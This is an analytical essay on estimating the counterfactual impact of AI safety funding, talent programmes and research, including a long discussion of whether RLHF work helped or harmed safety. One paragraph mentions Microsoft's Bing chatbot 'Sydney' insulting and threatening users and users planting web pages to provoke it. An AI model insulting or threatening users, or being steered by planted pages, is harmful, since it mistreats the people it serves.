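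Funging matters a lot in AI safety because one funder, Coefficient Giving, is so large. Bergal's team there alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If a small donor gives $100,000 to a fellowship that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded by the same amount, M and F are both $100,000, and the formula reduces to b × $100,000. The donor in effect pays for whatever Coefficient Giving funds next, however good the fellowship is.

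### What the programmes report

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had published any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

The simplest reports count what happened to participants. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition, denominator or method for this figure. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs a large mentoring programme, counted a total of about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after its programmes. It thinks its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of these moves, based on surveys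 before and after and the fact that many of the people had used no other programme. This is some evidence that other programmes weren't responsible, but it doesn't show what the 80 people would have done without any programme.

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named something the team funded among their four most important influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Since each person could name four influences, these figures measure contribution and can overlap. The survey also missed anyone who took the same courses and then lost interest. It supports Bergal's view that deliberate efforts can change careers, but it doesn't establish how many careers they changed.

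In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Only 46% of alumni responded, so even if every answer was right, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have entered the field anyway. A newer survey has 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they are mostly engaged and successful alumni whose views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

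Two models built for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, are meant to estimate the counterfactual explicitly. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize, a workshop and a social event, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers courses, stipends and a university group. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, and compare the research expected with a programme to the research expected without it. Dividing the extra years by the cost gives an average for the programme as it ran, which is weak evidence of what an additional dollar would achieve. The estimates also depend on guesses about participants' ability. A reader who inspected the student model's code found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where a tenfold difference in the write-up had come from.

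*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates a marginal figure instead, the value of one more early-career researcher. Under assumptions its author considers very conservative, that value is equivalent to donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. The calculation accounts for replaceability, and raising the assumed chance that someone else would have done the work from 50% to 90% cuts the value by a factor of five. The author endorses the post only as an illustration of what AI-sceptical assumptions imply.

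### Would the job have stayed empty?

Even a perfect estimate of what Maya would have done otherwise leaves out the person who would have got her job. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the participant would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have hired someone just as good. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition.

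Suppose the lab's next candidate would have done 80% as well as Maya. The fellowship had a 40% chance of making the difference, so its contribution to the lab's research is 0.4 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $80,000, rather than $400,000. The fellowship's total contribution also includes the value of whatever the displaced candidate does instead, which could be nothing or almost as much as the value of Maya's job.

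The next candidate is stronger for some roles than for others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review by Weronika Żurek, finds plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. According to Thomas-Walters, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Kairos similarly now thinks the field is shorter on generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, than on researchers.

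The average cost of Kairos's placements when it had three staff is a poor guide to the cost or value of later ones. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years. If Kairos placed another 80 people in that time, each would cost $625,000, and it would need 500 placements to bring the cost down to $100,000. These figures count the whole grant, though some of it will also go to new organisations and other projects. Each additional junior researcher is also probably worth less to the field than the last, which is why Kairos has moved towards generalists.

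Averages can also mislead within a single cohort. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training camps, says the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Suppose each place costs 20, the top three later do work worth 100 each, and the others do work worth 15 each. The alumni's work is worth 480 in total, or 32 per place, which is more than a place costs. But if a sixteenth participant resembled the weaker 12, her work would be worth 15 and her place would cost 20.

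Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If the top three had a 90% chance of doing the same work anyway, and the others only 20%, the camp adds 30 through the top three and 144 through the rest, for a total of 174, well below its cost. Although the top three account for most of the alumni's achievements, they account for little of the camp's effect. Nobody knows which percentages are realistic, and a defender of the camp could fairly say that a small boost to an exceptional person might be worth more than estimated here.

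Most of these programmes score their applicants and reject the majority, so they could cheaply compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it 18 months later, as Thomas-Walters suggests. This would estimate the effect on the next person admitted, which a funder needs to know before paying for 70 places instead of 60. But the cohorts are small. With 100 people on each side of the cutoff, and half of the near-misses working in safety anyway, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. She therefore wants programmes to pool their data.

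Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place can also understate the combined effect of fellowships, because the field has many programmes and someone who misses one may join another. If every near-miss did that and fared equally well, each fellowship would have a measured effect of zero, even though the field might lose many of its recruits if all the fellowships closed.

Kidd objects to a proposal in the comments to randomise admissions because volunteer mentors choose the fellows, weaker choices would waste the mentors' time, and results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to comparing past applicants, which changes nobody's admission.

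### Credit for speed

Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work as fast as possible, and only secondarily to recruit people who would never have come otherwise. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of respondents said the fellowship brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Claiming credit for speeding up a publication is a smaller claim than taking credit for all of it, and usually easier to believe.

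The same arithmetic applies to discoveries. If a technique would have been found T months later anyway, and it does b units of good a month once in use, the discoverer's contribution is

T × b + the change in what followed.

A technique that does 10 units of good a month for ten years does 1,200 units in total. If someone else would have found it six months later, the discoverer's contribution is 60 units (5% of the total) plus the second term.

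The second term can be larger than the first. If other researchers were waiting for the technique, their results come six months earlier too. The person who would have found it later is free to work on something else. But if the next step also needs faster computers that won't exist for three years, finding the technique early doesn't bring that step forward.

The value of a safety technique often depends on whether it is ready before a dangerous system is. If such a system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, having the technique six months sooner raises the chance that it is ready in time by 5 percentage points. If the discovery behind the technique also brings the dangerous system two months closer, the gain in lead time is only four months.

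### The dispute over human feedback

People have argued about this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

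Christiano never thought RLHF would solve the whole problem, because people can't always tell whether an AI system's actions are good. He wanted to get the simple version done so that researchers could work on its failures. Before 2017, he says, most researchers thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same technical components. Building RLHF also taught safety researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

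Critics say it made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano gave several answers. RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As it came to matter more, it was "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". And holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt catch-up later. In a footnote he added afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. (The two guesses agree, as 0.3% of four years is about four days.)

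Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He didn't think others were about to develop RLHF, because the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

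Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every comparable event, from the invention of transformers to decisions by Google's leaders, got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

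That objection fails, for a reason Maya's case makes familiar. A reader pointed out that two co-founders who need each other can each claim the whole company. Christiano himself then noted a statistical reason. For independent causes it is variances that add up, not effects, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred causes could each move it by $10 billion:

100 × 10² = 100².

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5% of it, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards building it. He worried even more that Microsoft and Google would now race each other.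 These are all guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole. RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect, and Christiano's work on RLHF for a smaller part.

### What later evidence showed

A few days into the debate, news came that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. But it's impossible to tell from the number of users how much of the effect was due to RLHF and how much to the free chat window.

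Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF because it differed from ChatGPT in several ways. In February it insulted and threatened users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka took this to mean that RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. It could also search the web, and users planted pages there to provoke it. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running GPT-4, a different model from the one behind ChatGPT. The comparison does make it more plausible that RLHF helps mainly by preventing very bad answers, which tests of average quality would miss.

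The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences. But text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, and some people would call its training a form of RLHF. The effect of "removing RLHF" is therefore as ill-defined as the effect of removing obesity in Levine's example, until someone specifies whether it means removing the ratings too or only the reinforcement learning.

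The argument was still unsettled in 2026. Kidd said that year that outsiders would struggle to evaluate programmes like his, and one reason he gave was serious disagreement over whether RLHF had been good or bad for safety.

### The same counterfactual for harm and benefit

Habryka also objected that, in earlier conversations, people had defended RLHF research partly by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. If so, he argued, they couldn't reasonably call its harms inevitable later. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF and had only wanted it to happen sooner.

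Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits.

To see who is right, suppose RLHF does 3 units of good for safety and 2 units of harm each month for five years.

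| Without the safety researchers, RLHF arrives | Benefit caused | Harm caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 | 120 | +60 |
| A year later | 36 | 24 | +12 |
| At the same time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An advocate who takes the benefit from the top row and the harm from the bottom row gets +180, while a critic who does the reverse gets −120. Taking both figures from the same row always gives a positive result or zero. If the monthly harm were larger than the monthly benefit, every row but the last would be negative. How inevitable RLHF was therefore changes the size of the net impact but not its sign, and the commenter's dilemma works only for someone who already believes that the harm outweighs the good.

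The harms and benefits of the same work may have different alternatives. If companies would have made chatbots just as appealing by some cruder method without RLHF, the commercial harm would have come just as soon, but safety researchers would have learned nothing. Christiano believes something like this. He also thinks the early work came before RLHF was worth much commercially, so it could give safety researchers a lead of years while bringing products forward by only days. It is legitimate to treat the benefits and harms differently in this way, but he has to argue for each separately.

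He also supplied the best evidence against his work's impact. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, which he finds the most compelling argument against that impact. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting at about a hundredth of the model size they turned out to need. If the next step had to wait for larger models anyway, much of the head start was wasted. He estimates the harm at a few days but gives no comparable figure for the benefit, such as how many months earlier researchers began useful work on the harder problems. Without one, both his conclusion that the work was valuable and his critics' conclusion that it wasn't rest on judgement.

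Training programmes face the same test. Some of their alumni will join AI companies and speed up capabilities. If a programme says its safety researchers would not have entered the field without it, it should assume the same about its alumni who work on capabilities, unless it has evidence of a difference. A commenter on Kairos's announcement argued that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected. With 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, adding one of each enlarges the first group by about 1% and the second by 10%. But another commenter worried that companies need a certain amount of safety work before they can release a more powerful model. If a shortage of safety work is what delays releases, the extra safety researcher speeds companies up as well.
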